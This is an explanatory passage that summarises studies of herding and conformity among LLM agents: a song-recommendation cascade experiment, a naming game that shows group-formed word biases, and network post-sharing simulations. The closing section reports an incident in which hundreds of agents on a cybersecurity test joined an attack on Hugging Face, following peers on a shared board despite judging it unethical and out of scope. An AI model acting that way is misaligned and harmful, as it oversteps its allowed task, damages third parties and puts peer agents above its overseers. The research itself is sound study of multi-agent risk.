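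The table shows how well two measures predicted a song's popularity in the worlds with ordered lists. The first is the song's popularity in the world without counts. The second is its popularity among the first 30 agents, which Hashemi and colleagues compared with the choices of all later agents.

| Group | Correlation with popularity without counts | Correlation with the first 30 choosers |
|---|---|---|
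| People (Music Lab) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

A high figure in the last column doesn't prove copying, because the first 30 agents may have chosen the same songs that later agents would have chosen anyway. That may be largely true of GPT-5, where both figures are high. In Gemma 3 4B, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly, although that ranking was only weakly related to what the model recommended without counts.

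OpenAI's models appear near both ends of the table, so a model's developer again predicts little about how far it diverges from its independent choices. Ability predicts more, as models with higher scores on a general index of intelligence diverged less, with a correlation of −0.85 in the worlds with ordered lists. This agrees with Hussain and Nielbo's finding that more accurate models conform less. But the reasoning models also scored much higher on the index than the others (32 on average, against 11), so 13 models aren't enough to separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. GPT-5 nano diverged a great deal even though it is a reasoning model.

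*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) claims the opposite, that cascades get much stronger in larger models. It reports that models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time when they judged applications in sequence, and corrected errors less than 0.1% of the time. The paper concludes that later agents repeated the first agent's decision, but shared preferences could also produce agreement that high. Hedged wording from one agent, such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", raised the rate of denials by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data, which is clearer evidence of influence between agents.

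Cascades do less harm if later agents correct them. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the ranking from the world without counts. In Music Lab, the later choices were closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, the later choices were sometimes closer and sometimes further away, and the average change was about zero in the worlds with ordered lists. The small Gemma had plenty to correct, unlike models such as GPT-5, which had stayed fairly close to their own preferences. The models might still have corrected the cascades in longer runs.

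On average, the models diverged from their independent choices about four times as far as people did when the lists were ordered, and about nine times as far when the order was random. These ratios are rough because people listened to the songs and downloaded them, while models read lyrics and recommended songs to others. Some of the models' copying was reasonable, since a count of earlier recommendations is arguably relevant to what others will like.

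The models also concentrated on fewer songs than people did before seeing any counts. On a scale where 0 means every song is equally popular, inequality averaged 0.45 among the models and 0.19 among people. Shared preferences therefore produced some of the agreement in these worlds, and the counts added to it or shifted it to other songs.

### Agreeing on a word

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which no agent sees a running total. It used the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds.

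In the preprint *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), the prompt never mentions a group. The example prompt describes a 100-round game between two players, so an agent doesn't know that its partner keeps changing and can't be trying to fit in with the whole population. It still has a good reason to match its partner, because the game rewards matching.

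Flint and colleagues tested Phi-4, GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 11 pairs of words. Running the models for every choice in a huge group would be impractical. But an agent with five rounds of memory can have only 1,365 different histories, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word after each history. A program could then simulate large groups by looking up these probabilities. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that group sizes ranged from two agents to a million.

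The shortcut seems sound. The researchers compared the recorded probabilities with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 histories and found significant differences in four histories, about as many as chance would produce.

Groups nearly always settled on one word, but not always the one that agents preferred at the start. The interactions had three kinds of effect:

- **Strengthening a preference.** Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on it more often than individual agents chose it.
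- **Creating a preference.** GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically always.
- **Reversing a preference.** Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The models differed in ways their first choices didn't predict. Agents from all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet Phi-4 and QwQ groups moved towards "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups towards "his". Llama groups of 24 almost always chose the same word from a given pair, while GPT-4o groups of that size had only mild preferences.

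The group size at which the outcome became certain also varied, from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Large Llama groups never settled on one word when the pair was "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

Large groups were predictable in the naming game but not in the song experiment. In the song experiment, agents act in sequence, so the first few act when almost nobody else has, and every later agent sees the result, however many there are. In the naming game, thousands of pairs start at the same time, so their early luck largely cancels out, leaving any small, consistent tendency in how agents respond to each other.

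### Why testing one agent doesn't predict the group

The usual test of a model's preference is to ask it once, with no history. This measures its initial choice, but a group's outcome also depends on how its members respond to agreement and disagreement.

A simplified naming game shows the difference. Suppose each agent repeats its word after a match. After a mismatch, it picks word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time, whichever word it used before. Both agents in a mismatched pair then pick A with probability 0.36, which adds one user of A, and both pick B with probability 0.16, which removes one. Otherwise they pick different words again, and the number of agents using A stays the same. A mismatch is therefore more than twice as likely to add a user of A as to remove one.

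If s is the chance that an agent starts with A, and r is 0.16 ÷ 0.36, the chance that a group of N agents ends on A is

(1 − (1 − s + s × r)ᴺ) ÷ (1 − rᴺ)

| Number of agents | Agents have no initial preference (s = 0.5) | Agents initially prefer B (s = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 49% |
| 3 | 68% | 58% |
| 10 | 96% | 92% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99% |

In the last column, an agent asked alone prefers B, two agents are about equally likely to end on either word, and ten agents nearly always end on A. The agents are the same in every row. Testing one agent's first choice would measure s but not how the agent responds to a mismatch, which decides the outcome in a large group.

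That response is still a property of one agent, and researchers can measure it by giving the agent a history. Flint and colleagues did this for all 1,365 histories and recorded the probabilities. Baumann and Starnini (2026) argue more generally in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that tests on one agent can predict a group's behavior if they show the agent what it will see in the group.

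Baumann and Starnini simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running on a small Mistral model. A few agents start by sharing a political post. The others learn how many of the accounts they follow have shared it and decide whether to share it too. To predict the result, Baumann and Starnini asked the model the same question 200 times for each combination of the number of accounts followed and the number that had shared the post.

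The percentage of accounts that had shared a post wasn't enough to predict whether an agent would share it. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that used only the percentage were wrong about how far posts would spread, particularly in networks where some agents followed many more accounts than others. Predictions that used both the number of accounts that had shared and the total number of accounts closely matched the full simulations, including the point at which a post suddenly spread to most of the network.

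Whether agents shared a post also depended on its content. When one of three accounts had shared a post, an agent shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. In a sparse network, where agents followed about two accounts on average, the gun post jumped from an initial 1.6% of agents to 73%, while the other posts spread gradually.

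This method works because the agents have no memory and base each decision only on the post and two numbers. An agent in the AI Village has months of notes and a long chat to read, so nobody could test it on every situation it might meet. The prompt told the agents to maximise engagement, which gave them a reason to share whatever was already popular.

Neither study can show how much helpfulness training contributes. All four models in the naming game were instruction-tuned, and Flint and colleagues say that the effects of pretraining, later training and the prompt are hard to separate. But agents that earn points for matching a partner, or share a post to get attention, have a reason to converge even without a tendency to be agreeable.

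### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread, over 90% quickly joined. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and generally tended to help their "peers". The agents developed norms such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, mainly to avoid getting in each other's way, but their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. About 95% of those involved were copies of one unreleased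 model, and many had been given impossible tasks, so it is hard to tell how many followed the others and how many would have joined anyway.
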